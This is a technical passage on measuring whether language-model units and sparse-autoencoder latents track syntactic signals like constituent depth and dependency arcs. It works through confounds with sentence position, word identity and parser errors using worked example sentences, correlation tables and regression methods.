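In the most recent study, *Processing at Phrase Boundaries During Self-Paced Reading* (2026), Hooper, Dengler and colleagues measured the reading times of 35 people who pressed a key to bring up each word of sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased was brown". Participants read more slowly at the end of the relative clause when more nodes closed there (p < 0.001). The number of closings had no significant effect on the next word (p = 0.857) or on the last word of the sentence (p = 0.920).

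An effect at the boundary word is a little surprising if readers can't be sure of the boundary until the next word. However, every sentence followed one of four patterns, so readers could have learned where the clause would end. Also, in "that the dog chased", the object of "chased" has already appeared, so little more could follow in the clause.

The result comes from a preprint and is not very secure either. When Hooper and colleagues added sentence type and the plausibility of the meaning to the analysis, closings no longer had a significant overall effect (p = 0.894), though their effect varied with sentence type (p = 0.017). Some readers, particularly fast ones, slowed down more on the word after the boundary than on the word at the boundary. A test of closings in a language model should therefore include both words.

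### Moving the value to a later word

A value that becomes certain only at a later word can be moved to that word. For closes, a delay of one word is usually enough, so the five closings at "cat" move to "slept". The closing at the full stop has no later word in its sentence, so it either drops out or moves to the first word of the next sentence.

However, this introduces new confounds. "Slept" is also the main verb, the root and the start of a verb phrase, so a unit that detects any of these would seem to detect the five closings. A boundary before a different kind of word can help distinguish these possibilities. In "The dog chased the cat when it rained", for example, the object ends just before "when".

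No fixed delay works for head offset, because the head of "The" comes one word later and the head of "dog" comes five words later. An alternative is to count each arc's length at the later of its two words, when a model has read both. The totals at each word are then 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, 5 and 1, which still sum to 13.

In this version, not every word has a value for its own head. "Chased" gets a single value, 3, for two arcs. "Dog" gets 1, for the arc from "The", so the test no longer covers what the model predicts at "dog" about later words.

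### Parsing each prefix

Another remedy is to parse only the words the model has read so far. For each word, a parser builds a tree from the start of the sentence up to that word, and the signal's value comes from that tree. The running example would need eight trees instead of one.

Parsing each prefix separately can give misleading values, which is a bigger problem than the computing time. A parser trained on complete sentences will treat "The dog that chased the" as a complete sentence and analyze the last word oddly. It also closes every open phrase at the end of each prefix, so the number of phrases closing at the last word would always equal that word's constituent depth. When a word's head is still to come, the parser has to attach the word to something on its left or make it the root.

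Parsers that work from left to right avoid some of this dependence on later words. Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues (2024), in *Multipath parsing in the brain*, built a dependency parser that uses only the words so far. On the Penn Treebank's test sentences, it gave 92.6% of words the right head. Its labelled score was 90.3, about five points below that of the full-sentence parser that Ezquerro and colleagues reported. Those scores are for finished trees, and the tree for a prefix is harder to check because a treebank contains no trees for prefixes.

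This parser also gets its information about each prefix from a language model, BLOOM. If the unit being scored is in a similar model, the parser and that model could make the same mistakes, and the match would look better than it should.

### Weighting the possibilities

A prefix often allows several analyses, and choosing only the best one hides that uncertainty. Franzluebbers and colleagues tested whether listeners consider several analyses at once, using brain scans of 49 English speakers and 35 Chinese speakers who heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. They calculated how unexpected a parser's steps were at each word, using either its most probable analysis or its top five. The five-analysis version fitted the scans better in both languages.

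Their measure can't include ever more analyses, because the probabilities eventually add up to 1 and every word then looks completely expected. A weighted average of a signal doesn't have this problem. If $c$ runs over the possible continuations after word $i$, the average is

$$e_i = \sum_c p(c \mid w_1, \dots, w_i)\, f(s_c, T_c, i),$$

where $s_c$ is the sentence completed by $c$ and $T_c$ is its tree. This is the same $e_i$ that sets the ceiling on the score. Suppose that a quarter of the sentences that begin with "The" have an outer noun phrase there, with three openings, and that the rest have two. The averaged value of opens is then 2.25 at "The" in both "The dog slept" and the running sentence, as it should be for a model that can't yet tell them apart.

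In practice, the average has to be estimated from samples. A language model generates many continuations of each prefix, a parser analyses them, and the signal's values are averaged. With 100 continuations for each word in the test set of the English Web Treebank, the parser would build about 2.5 million trees, and its errors would affect every average.

Choosing a language model to generate the continuations is also difficult. The model under test provides the expectations that its activations could reflect, but the signal then partly describes that model's own output, so a unit that only predicts the next word may match it. Using another model avoids this circularity, but its expectations may differ from those of the model under test. Scoring the unit against signals from both models would at least show how much the choice matters.

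### Models that read in both directions

Bidirectional models such as BERT do not have this problem, because their activation at "dog" can depend on "slept". The value +5 can therefore be fairly tested at "dog" without any delay or averaging. If a signal matches units in BERT but not in a left-to-right model, the difference may be due to BERT's access to later words, although the two models usually differ in size and training data too.

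A left-to-right model can get some of the same advantage if the sentence appears twice in its context. At "dog" in the second copy, it has already processed "slept" in the first. But the model can also predict words in the second copy by copying from the first, so its activations there may differ from those on unrepeated text for reasons unrelated to syntax. Repeating an unrelated sentence in the same way would help show which changes come from the repetition itself.

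## How the signals overlap with one another and with sentence position

Moving the five closings at "cat" one word later makes them coincide with the main verb, but signals also overlap without any shift. Some overlap holds by definition. For example, constituent depth equals opens at the first word of any sentence, because nothing has closed yet. Other overlap depends on the language. English words, for instance, tend to be more deeply embedded later in the sentence. More text can help separate signals that overlap because of the language, but not signals that overlap by definition.

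### Relations that hold in every tree

Let $d_i$, $o_i$ and $c_i$ be the constituent depth, opens and closes of word $i$. Running the bracket counter from the start of the sentence gives

$$d_i = \sum_{j \le i} o_j - \sum_{j < i} c_j.$$

Eight constituents open at or before "cat" and two close before it, so its depth is 6. Subtracting $c_i$, the number of constituents that close at word $i$, from the depth $d_i$ gives the word's shared depth, $d_i - c_i$.

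Each constituent adds one to the depth of every word it covers, so the depths in a sentence add up to the total length of its constituents. In the running sentence, both totals are 30, which makes the average depth 3.75.

Every sentence has as many constituent openings as closings, so the two counts correlate perfectly if a test sums or averages them over each sentence, however much they differ from word to word. Only a word-by-word test can distinguish a unit that tracks openings from one that tracks closings.

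In a tree without one-word phrases, no word both opens and closes a constituent. The product $o_i c_i$ of the opening and closing signals is therefore 0 at every word, and their covariance within the sentence is minus the product of their means. The two signals therefore correlate negatively in such trees, in any language, and can correlate positively only if some phrases have a single word.

Constituent depth is the sum of the per-label depths. Capping a label's depth at 1 gives membership in spans with that label, so membership can be computed from per-label depth but not the reverse.

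In a dependency tree, a word's depth is its head's depth plus one. This relation links two different words, so it doesn't make any signal redundant at a single word. Total arc length also equals the number of arcs crossing each gap between words, summed over all gaps, but this equality holds only for whole sentences, so it doesn't make any signal redundant at a single word either.

### Signals that cannot enter one regression together

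A regression estimates what each signal contributes while the others stay constant. That is impossible if one signal is an exact sum or difference of the others. Suppose a unit's activation equals constituent depth. Then it also equals shared depth plus closes, and a regression with all three signals fits equally well with all the weight on depth, all of it on the other two, or any mixture. Some programs drop one signal and others divide the weight among all three, but neither result is evidence about which signals the unit tracks.

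| Signals | Exact relation | How many can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent depth, shared depth, closes | depth = shared depth + closes | two |
| Constituent depth, opens, the previous word's shared depth | depth = previous shared depth + opens | two |
| Constituent depth and the depth for every label | depth = sum over labels | all but one |
| Head offset, arc length, length if the head is to the right, length if it is to the left | arc length = right + left; offset = right − left | two |
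| Position, words remaining, sentence length | position + remaining = length | two |

Giglio and colleagues could put opens, closes and open nodes (the same as shared depth) into one regression because they left out depth. But researchers often add the previous word's values too, in case a unit responds late, and this can create a new exact relation. The change in shared depth from one word to the next always equals opens minus closes at the second word. A regression with opens, closes, shared depth and the previous word's shared depth therefore can't separate their effects, although none of the four looks redundant.

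Subtracting each sentence's mean from every signal has a similar effect. Sentence length becomes 0 everywhere, and position and words remaining become exact opposites.

A regression can usually include both membership and the count for the same label, because membership is the count capped at 1, and capping is not a linear operation. The exception is a phrase type that never nests within itself in the sample. In the running sentence, no word is inside more than one VP, so VP membership and the VP count are identical.

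Overlap that is strong but not exact has a standard measure, the variance inflation factor. For signal $j$ it is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the signal's variance that the other signals explain together. It is 1 if they explain nothing and infinite if the relation is exact. The standard error of the signal's weight grows with its square root.

### What position forces

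Depth equals opens at the first word and closes at the last word, and these values are at least 1 because the whole sentence begins and ends there. Yngve's depth is 0 at the last word because nothing follows it. A unit that responds only to sentence edges would therefore appear to track all of these signals to some degree.

Head offset has the tightest limits. In a sentence of $n$ words, the offset of word $i$ lies between $-(i-1)$ and $n-i$, so the first word's offset can't be negative and the last word's can't be positive. To see how much this matters, pick each word's head at random from the other $n-1$ words. (The result needn't be a tree, but it shows what position does by itself.) The positions of all the words add up to $n(n+1)/2$, so the average position of the others is $(n(n+1)/2 - i)/(n-1)$. Subtracting $i$ gives the expected offset:

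$$\frac{n\left(\frac{n+1}{2} - i\right)}{n-1}.$$

If each word's head is chosen at random from the other words in an eight-word sentence, the average signed offset to the head falls in equal steps from +4 at the first word to −4 at the last. The correlation between offset and position is $-\sqrt{n/(2(n-1))}$, which is −0.76 for eight words and weakens only to about −0.71 as sentences get longer. A unit that tracked only word position would therefore match these random arcs fairly well.

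Real arcs are much shorter than random ones, so the limits matter mainly for the first and last few words. Even so, the correlation in the running example sentence is −0.61, excluding the root.

With random heads, the expected arc length in an eight-word sentence is 4 at both ends and about 2.3 in the middle. Arc length therefore depends on position, but its correlation with position is exactly 0 because the fall in the first half cancels the rise in the second.

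Sentence position doesn't by itself raise or lower constituent depth. Binarising a long flat phrase makes depth rise from left to right if the result is right-branching and fall if it is left-branching. When depth rises with position in a corpus, the cause is the language or the way annotators draw the trees.

### The running sentence in one table

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
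|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Constituent depth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Dependency depth | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared depth | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Yngve's depth | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside any NP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
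| Head offset | +1 | +5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −2 | none | −1 |
| Arc length | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |

These rows give the following correlations. Those with head offset or arc length leave out the root, "slept".

| | Const. depth | Dep. depth | Opens | Closes | Any NP | Offset | Arc length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 0.83 | | | | | | |
| Opens | 0.09 | 0.19 | | | | | |
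| Closes | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.55 | | | | |
| Inside any NP | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.05 | | | |
| Head offset | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.32 | 0.26 | | |
| Arc length | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.46 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.63 | |
| Position | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.60 | 0.34 | −0.76 | −0.61 | −0.32 |

The two depths and NP membership are all high in the relative clause and low at the end of the sentence, so a unit that tracked any one of them would score well on the other two. Arc length is almost unrelated to constituent depth because "dog" has by far the longest arc but is one of the shallower words. Yngve's depth isn't in the second table, but it correlates with position at −0.92, so it is hard to distinguish from the number of words left in the sentence.

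The correlation of −0.19 between constituent depth and position is misleading because depth rises almost linearly over the first six words, where the correlation is 0.97, then drops from 6 to 2 and 1. A straight line in position explains only 4% of the variance in depth over the eight words, but adding the square of position raises this to 72%. Controlling for position with a straight line would therefore remove almost nothing, and a unit whose activation rose and fell with position would still look like a depth unit.

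Eight words are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to establish facts about English. Even if the words were independent, a correlation over eight of them would have to exceed 0.71 in absolute value to differ significantly from 0, and most of the values above don't.

### Why depth rises through an English sentence

English tends to put the head of a phrase before the longer material that goes with it. A verb comes before its object, a preposition before its noun phrase, and a noun before its relative clause. Each new phrase therefore opens inside the last part of the previous one, a pattern linguists call right-branching. Depth rises as the phrases open, and many of them close at once at the end.

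Constituent depth closely tracks word position in "She said he knew they left". The depths are 2, 2, 5, 5, 8 and 8, and they correlate with position at 0.96. The dependency depths are 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 2, and they correlate with position at only 0.66 because each subject is one level deeper than the verb after it.

Long subjects are the main exception to the tendency for constituent depth to increase with position, because they come before the verb. Excluding the full stop, the correlation between depth and position is 0.25 in "The dog that chased the cat slept", where the relative clause modifies the subject, and 0.95 in "The dog chased the cat that slept", where it modifies the object. The strength of the correlation in English text therefore depends partly on how often writers use long subjects.

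Coopmans and colleagues give a Dutch sentence that means "The student has seen a documentary about the universe", in which the word for "seen" comes last. To show what changes when the verb moves, the table lists the English words in both Dutch and English word order, with each word's constituent depth within the verb phrase. Depth counts the VP and the nodes below it.

| Order | Word and depth |
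|---|---|
| English | seen 1, a 3, documentary 3, about 3, the 4, universe 4 |
| Dutch | a 3, documentary 3, about 3, the 4, universe 4, seen 1 |

Every word has the same depth in both orders, but depth correlates with position at 0.88 in the English order and −0.29 in the Dutch one, only because the shallowest word has moved from the beginning to the end. The VP also has different boundaries. In the English order, it opens at "seen" and closes with three other phrases at "universe". In the Dutch order, it opens with two other phrases at "a" and closes alone at "seen".

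Dutch still puts prepositions and nouns first in their phrases. A consistently head-final language such as Japanese also puts the relative clause before its noun. "The dog that chased the cat slept" has roughly the order "cat chased dog slept" in such a language, and with one node per clause, depth falls steadily from 5 to 4, 3 and 2. Reported speech has an order like "she he left said", with depths of 2, 4, 4 and 2. The correlation between depth and position is 0 here, even though depth rises and then falls. A correction for position that works on English text could therefore be wrong in both direction and shape for Japanese.

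The direction of branching also depends on the grammar used to build the trees. Stanojević and colleagues use Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which allows more groupings than ordinary phrase structure. In "Mary reads papers", CCG can first join "reads" with "papers", or first join "Mary" with "reads" to make a sentence that still lacks an object. Both analyses give the sentence the same meaning, but the word depths are 1, 2 and 2 in the first and 2, 2 and 1 in the second, so the correlation between depth and position changes from 0.87 to −0.87.

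Branching also determines how depth grows with sentence length. In a binary tree that branches only to the right, the average depth is 4.4 for eight words and 8.4 for sixteen. In a perfectly balanced binary tree, it rises only from 3 to 4, and in a completely flat tree, it stays at 1. English trees contain some of each pattern, so their average depth should rise with length, but more slowly than in a purely right-branching tree.

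Differences in sentence length can make depth correlate with position across a set of sentences, even if depth doesn't change with position within any of them. Suppose half of the sentences have five words, all at depth 3, and half have ten words, all at depth 5. The average depth is then 4 at positions 1 to 5 and 5 at positions 6 to 10, because only the longer, deeper sentences have words at positions 6 to 10.

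### Correlations measured on real text

Most published figures come from brain research, where studies compare several word-by-word counts as explanations of the same recordings. In the table, "opens" is the count these studies call top-down, and "closes" is the one they call bottom-up.

| What correlates | Text and trees | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-corner count and opens | Dutch fairy tales, 8,551 words, trees drawn by hand | 0.80 | Coopmans and colleagues |
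| Left-corner count and closes | the same | 0.74 | Coopmans and colleagues |
| Left-corner count and opens, after smoothing over time | *The Little Prince* in English, Benepar parser | above 0.95 | Stanojević and colleagues |
| Opens from automatic trees and from corrected ones | spontaneous English speech, Stanford parser | 0.92 | Giglio and colleagues |
| Closes from automatic trees and from corrected ones | the same | 0.93 | Giglio and colleagues |

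In the running sentence, the left-corner count correlates at 0.17 with opens and 0.53 with closes, but one sentence is weak evidence about a corpus.

The main text of the Dutch study doesn't give the correlation between opens and closes, but it must be at least 0.19, because the two signals correlate with a third at 0.80 and 0.74. The correlation is therefore positive in the Dutch stories, although it is −0.55 in the running sentence and would have to be negative in any trees without one-word phrases.

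The annotation is a likely reason for the correlation between opens and closes. Coopmans and colleagues give every noun phrase and verb phrase an extra intermediate layer, so a one-word noun phrase opens and closes more than one node at the same word. Their trees also contain traces, silent elements that mark where a displaced phrase belongs, and they add each trace's nodes to every count for the next word. Both choices raise opens and closes together. The coefficients may also compare time points instead of words. Most time points fall between word onsets and have the value 0 on every count, which would also raise the correlation.

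The variance inflation factor is 9.75 for the left-corner count and 5.09 for opens. The other signals therefore explain about 90% of the variance in the left-corner count and 80% of the variance in opens. The standard error of the left-corner weight is about three times as large as it would be if the count were uncorrelated with the other signals.

*Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building* (Slaats, Meyer and Martin, 2024) uses what appear to be the same Dutch recordings, so its figures aren't independent evidence. It leaves out the left-corner count, which had a factor above 9.7. The factors for opens, closes, word frequency, surprisal and entropy (uncertainty about the next word) were then all below 3.5.

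Coopmans and colleagues found that the count of opens explained the most brain activity, while Slaats and colleagues found that the count of closes improved the fit and chose it for their main analysis. The overlap between the counts may not explain this difference, because the studies also used different regression methods and prepared the recordings differently. But when signals share this much variance, small choices like these can change which one seems to matter.

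Stanojević and colleagues computed the figure above 0.95 after smoothing their per-word counts to match brain scans, which register a slow change in blood flow. They spread each word's count over several seconds and then took one value every two seconds. This blends neighbouring words together, so it no longer matters much whether a node counts at one word or the next. Giglio and colleagues likewise found that opens and a copy of opens moved one word earlier became highly correlated after smoothing. Averaging a language model's activations over several tokens would blur the signals in the same way.

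The last two rows of the table show how much parser errors alone change the counts. Giglio and colleagues corrected the parser's trees for 170 sentences by hand, 39 of which had at least one error. The counts before and after correction correlate at 0.92 and 0.93. Two different signals that correlate above 0.9 in text like this are therefore about as similar as two versions of one signal that differ only by parser errors.

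#### Word frequency

Words such as "the", "of" and "that" are among the most frequent in English and often begin phrases, so opens should correlate with word frequency. Gao and colleagues show the correlations between log word frequency and the three node counts for *The Little Prince*, but only in a figure. In the Dutch stories, the variance inflation factors are below 3.5, so the other signals together explain at most 71% of the variance in word frequency, which is a loose upper limit on the overlap.

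Results from a language model are also indirect evidence that word frequency and opens overlap. Gao and colleagues scored each word at each layer of Llama-2-7B. The score is high when a layer's output resembles no single neuron's contribution much more than the others'. Word frequency and opens both predicted the score best in the lowest and highest layers. Overlap may explain this, but two unrelated signals could also happen to predict the score best in the same layers.

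#### Phrase-structure and dependency measures

Lopopolo and colleagues used two counts for each word of their Dutch stories. One was closes, from binary phrase-structure trees, and the other was the number of arcs that join the word to earlier words. They don't report how the two correlate, but they work out both for one English sentence:

| | The | man | saw | a | brown | dog | in | the | park |
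|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs to earlier words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The value of 1 for "park" looks like a mistake. They describe the word as having both its head ("in") and a dependent ("the") to its left, which makes two arcs. The total confirms this, because nine words have eight arcs and the printed values add up to seven. The correlation between the rows is 0.44 with the printed value and 0.69 with the corrected one, compared with 0.53 for the running sentence.

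Part of this overlap is built in, because if arcs connect all the words inside a phrase, the last word of any phrase with two or more words must have an arc to an earlier word. Closes can be above 0 without such an arc only at a one-word phrase, such as "that" in the running sentence. In binary trees, the two counts also have the same total, since $n$ words have $n-1$ phrasal nodes and $n-1$ arcs, so averages over whole sentences can't distinguish this pair either.

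#### Depth, position and length

None of these studies gives a coefficient in its main text for depth against position, depth against sentence length, or constituent depth against dependency depth, either for English or for head-final languages. The closest evidence comes from Giglio and colleagues, who remark that the number of open nodes tends to increase through the sentence. This agrees with the right-branching pattern but doesn't show how strong the trend is.

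Their transcripts also show that the answer depends on where sentences begin. Speech has no full stops, so they tried two ways of dividing it into sentences, averaging 9.4 and 14.9 words. In one example, a speaker paused for 2.6 seconds after "because". The division with shorter sentences starts a new one there, so position and depth both restart. Under the other division, the position count continues, and the words after "because" are inside a subordinate clause. Their brain results were similar under both divisions, but the correlation between depth and position might differ.

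### Computing the correlations for another text

The overlap depends on the language, the annotation and the kind of text, so it is safest to measure it on the same sentences on which a unit will be scored. The English Web Treebank has both constituency and dependency trees, so it can supply figures for the pairs missing above.

1. Compute all the signals on the same words, and decide first whether punctuation stays in the trees. Add position, sentence length and log word frequency as further columns.
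2. Leave out every word that lacks a value for any signal. This removes the roots if head offset is included, so a second matrix without head offset and arc length should keep them. If each pair of signals used a different set of words, the coefficients could contradict one another, and the variance inflation factors could come out meaningless.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlations over all words. Then subtract each sentence's mean from every column, drop sentence length and calculate them again. If two signals correlate in the first matrix but not in the second, they overlap because sentences differ from one another, often in length.
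4. Remove one signal from each exact relation and compute the variance inflation factors for the rest.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by drawing whole sentences at random, with replacement, and repeating the calculation many times. Drawing single words would make the results look too precise, because words in the same sentence share a tree.

A correlation matrix can't show that a signal rises and then falls across a sentence, so each signal also needs a table of means. The rows are bands of sentence length, such as 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 words, and the columns are word positions. Each cell should also give the number of words averaged. Each row shows how the signal changes with position in sentences of similar length, without the effect of short sentences dropping out. A second table should count positions from the end of the sentence, because English constituent closings collect there and counting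 from the start would scatter them over many columns.

Long sentences influence these figures more than the average length suggests because they contribute more words. Sentences in the Dutch fairy tales average 10.8 words, with a standard deviation of 5.95, but weighting each sentence by its length raises the average to about 14. Giving every sentence equal weight is a reasonable alternative, but the unit's score then needs the same weighting, or the matrix and the score will describe different samples.

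## Separating a syntactic signal from position, word identity and other signals

Suppose a unit's activation correlates at 0.6 with constituent depth and at 0.8 with position, and depth correlates at 0.7 with position in the same text. The 0.6 is weak evidence that the unit tracks syntax. A unit that tracked only position, with some unrelated noise, would already correlate with depth at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because deep words tend to come late.

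The partial correlation is what remains after removing everything that a straight line in position can predict about both the activation and the depth. With $a$ for activation, $d$ for depth and $p$ for position, it is

$$r_{ad \cdot p} = \frac{r_{ad} - r_{ap}\,r_{dp}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ap}^2)(1 - r_{dp}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.51}} \approx 0.09.$$

Controlling for depth instead, the partial correlation between activation and position is 0.67, so this unit is much more likely to be tracking position. The partial correlation with depth is sensitive to small changes in the raw correlations, though, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the raw correlation between activation and depth had been 0.65, the partial correlation would have been 0.21, and at 0.55 it would have been slightly negative.

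The formula also assumes linear relationships, but depth often rises and then falls across a sentence. A third assumption is that the control is measured without error, which is true of position but not of a signal from an automatic parser. Suppose a unit tracks only depth, with a correlation of 0.6, and depth correlates at 0.8 with clause depth. Controlling for true depth would reduce the unit's correlation with clause depth to 0. If the parser's depth correlates at only 0.9 with true depth, controlling for it leaves a correlation of 0.16, and the unit seems to track clause depth too.

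### Matched sampling

One can choose the words so that depth and position don't correlate, instead of correcting for position afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues did this in 2019 with a recurrent language model that had 1,300 hidden units. They used a small grammar to generate 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words. They measured depth with Nelson and colleagues' count of open nodes, the items still waiting to be joined. For "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the counts are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4, so depth rises almost in step with position until the subject ends.

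They drew words from these sentences so that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) was equally common. The sample contained 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences, a little over 110 for each combination. A linear regression on the activity of all the units predicted depth with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.85 on held-out data. Position can't account for this, since it doesn't predict depth in such a sample. Adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference.

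This makes the sample narrow and unusual. It contains no words from the beginning of a sentence, where high counts are impossible because the number of open nodes can't exceed the number of words so far. It also has far more deep words than ordinary text, which raises $R^2$. Depths spread evenly from 3 to 8 have a variance of 2.9, so an $R^2$ of 0.85 leaves errors with a variance of about 0.44. If the errors were just as large in text where depth had a variance of 1, $R^2$ would be 0.56.

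Matching on position also doesn't control for any of the other signals. Word frequency is a weak substitute for word identity, because "the" and "of" are both very frequent but play different roles in a tree. The 0.85 comes from 1,300 units combined, so it doesn't show that any single unit tracks depth. Matching works just as well for scoring single units, as long as the treebank has enough words in each combination.

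### Regression with position as categories

Matching discards most of the words. A regression can keep them all and still avoid the assumption of a straight line, if every position gets its own average:

$$a_i = \alpha_{p(i)} + \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha_{p(i)}$ is the average for the position of word $i$, $\beta$ is the effect of depth and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Only differences between words at the same position can now affect $\beta$. Two sentences with the same eight words show what the regression compares:

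| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject relative clause | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
| Constituent depth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Object relative clause | The | dog | chased | the | cat | that | slept | . |
| Constituent depth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Difference in depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

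A unit that tracks only position has the same value at position 7 in both sentences, while a unit that tracks depth should have very different values there. "Slept" is an especially good test word because its position, its identity and the full stop after it are the same in both sentences.

Position 7 is near the end of an eight-word sentence but near the start of a thirty-word one, so the categories should also account for sentence length, for example by using separate averages for each range of lengths. But averages over small categories fit noise. Over the 16 words in the table, position explains 70% of the variance in depth and word identity explains 61%. Grouping 16 random numbers into eight pairs would explain 47% of their variance on average.

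The model also assumes that one extra level of depth has the same effect everywhere. If depth matters only late in a sentence, $\beta$ will average that effect with zero effect earlier on.

### What residuals do and don't mean

A common way to control for position is to predict the activation from position and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. Doing the same for depth and correlating the two sets of residuals gives exactly the partial correlation. Many analyses residualise only the activation. In the opening case, this lowers the correlation from 0.09 to 0.07 and shrinks the estimated effect of depth to about half its correct size.

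Residuals are harder to interpret than to compute. The procedure attributes to position everything that position and depth explain together, so the residuals are not just the activation with the effect of position removed. For example, a unit that tracks only depth, with enough noise to lower its correlation with depth to 0.6, will also correlate at 0.42 with position because depth and position overlap. Its partial correlation with depth, holding position constant, will be 0.47. The drop from 0.6 to 0.47 isn't evidence that the unit partly tracks position. Unlike the unit in the opening case, this one has a partial correlation of 0 with position when depth is held constant.

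A partial correlation near 0 can also come from a sample in which depth and position are almost perfectly correlated. The estimate is then very uncertain, and the sensible conclusion is that the two can't be separated using this text.

### Gain on held-out sentences

Position is only one of the rivals, and a regression can test a signal against several at once:

1. Divide the text into two parts, keeping each sentence (and preferably each document) whole.
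2. On the first part, fit a baseline that predicts the activation from position, sentence length, the word itself and its neighbours.
3. Fit a second regression that also includes the signal.
4. Compare how much variance the two explain on the second part. The difference is the signal's gain.

In the opening case, with position as the only baseline, depth would raise the explained variance by only 0.003, from 0.640 to 0.643, despite its correlation of 0.6.

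In 2016, Kádár and colleagues predicted how much a sentence's representation changed when they left out a word, first from the word alone and then with its dependency relation, its position or both. The word alone explained 48% of the held-out variance in a network trained to predict images from captions, and 38% in a language model. Adding position raised the language model's figure considerably.

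As a check, they included a network that added up word vectors without access to word order. Relation and position still improved the predictions slightly, which they attribute to words in the second part that were missing from the first. When the baseline has no estimate for a word, even a crude syntactic label helps, so a small gain is expected even without a syntactic signal in the network. The same check is worth making on a unit from the model's first layer, before any mixing between tokens.

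The gain also depends on the form of the baseline. A baseline that adds up the effects of neighbouring words can't represent a unit that is active on "that" only after a noun. Such a unit would produce a gain for clause openings, even though two adjacent words are enough to explain its activity.

### Word identity

Word identity is probably the strongest alternative to a syntactic explanation of a latent's activation. The best evidence comes from work on reasoning rather than syntax. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text, in several models and layers. For each latent, they calculated the share of total activation that fell on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. That share was above half for 30% to 78%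 of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

They then inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary text. This clearly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents in their main runs, and 43% in two runs with older models. These percentages somewhat overstate the support for the word-identity explanation, because they use each latent's strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens and count even small effects. Still, a few words could activate most of the latents found by contrasting two kinds of text.

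Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to represent recurring words rather than behaviours that can take many forms. Training penalises the use of many latents at once, and a recurring word needs only one latent, whereas a varied behaviour needs many. The argument relies on a simplified model of training, but it should also apply to syntax, because English marks much of its structure with short, frequent words.

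If a latent activates mostly on a few tokens, that is weaker evidence against it tracking syntax than against it tracking reasoning, because even a perfect detector of clause openings would activate mostly on "that", "to", "when", "because" and similar words. A better test is whether its activation on the same word changes with the structure, as with "that" in "the dog that slept" and "that dog slept".

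#### Subtracting each token's mean

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, apply this idea to every token at once. They were looking for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Before doing so, they averaged the vectors of all occurrences of each token and subtracted that average from each occurrence. For a single unit, the same step is

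$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i - \bar{a}_{w(i)},$$

where $\bar{a}_{w(i)}$ is the unit's mean activation on the token $w(i)$. Subtracting the signal's mean for that token as well turns the score into a comparison within words. In the two sentences above, "slept" has a mean depth of 4 and contributes −2 and +2, while the full stop contributes 0 both times. For a latent, it's safer to subtract from the latent's own activations than to alter the vector that goes into the autoencoder, which never saw such vectors in training.

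Subtracting each token's mean activation removes only a constant for each token. If a unit is active on "that" after nouns and on "to" after verbs, its activation still varies between occurrences of the same word, and this variation looks syntactic. Rare words are also a problem, because a token that occurs only once always gets a value of 0.

The subtraction can also remove too much. "Because" nearly always opens a clause, so it adds almost no variation to the score, even if the unit tracks clauses. A score that falls to zero may mean that the unit detects particular words, or that the text has too few words whose role varies.

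#### A baseline of word sequences

Kádár and colleagues controlled for neighbouring words by including them in the same model as the units. They trained a classifier to predict each word's dependency relation from the units' activations together with the word itself and the words just before it, taken singly and in sequences of up to four. A unit then gets a large weight only if it helps to predict the relation beyond what those words provide.

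Some of the units they selected this way still looked lexical. One of the best predictors of possessives in the language model was most active on "his", "her" and "their". A unit like that can replace many word weights with one, which is probably why it kept a large weight. So this baseline is good for ruling out units that add nothing beyond word identity, but the remaining units need to be tested on words that weren't used to select them.

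### Constructed sentences

All of these methods need text with words for which the competing signals differ. Researchers can create those differences directly by constructing sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences for their 2025 study of probes, and always scored the arc between a subject and its verb.

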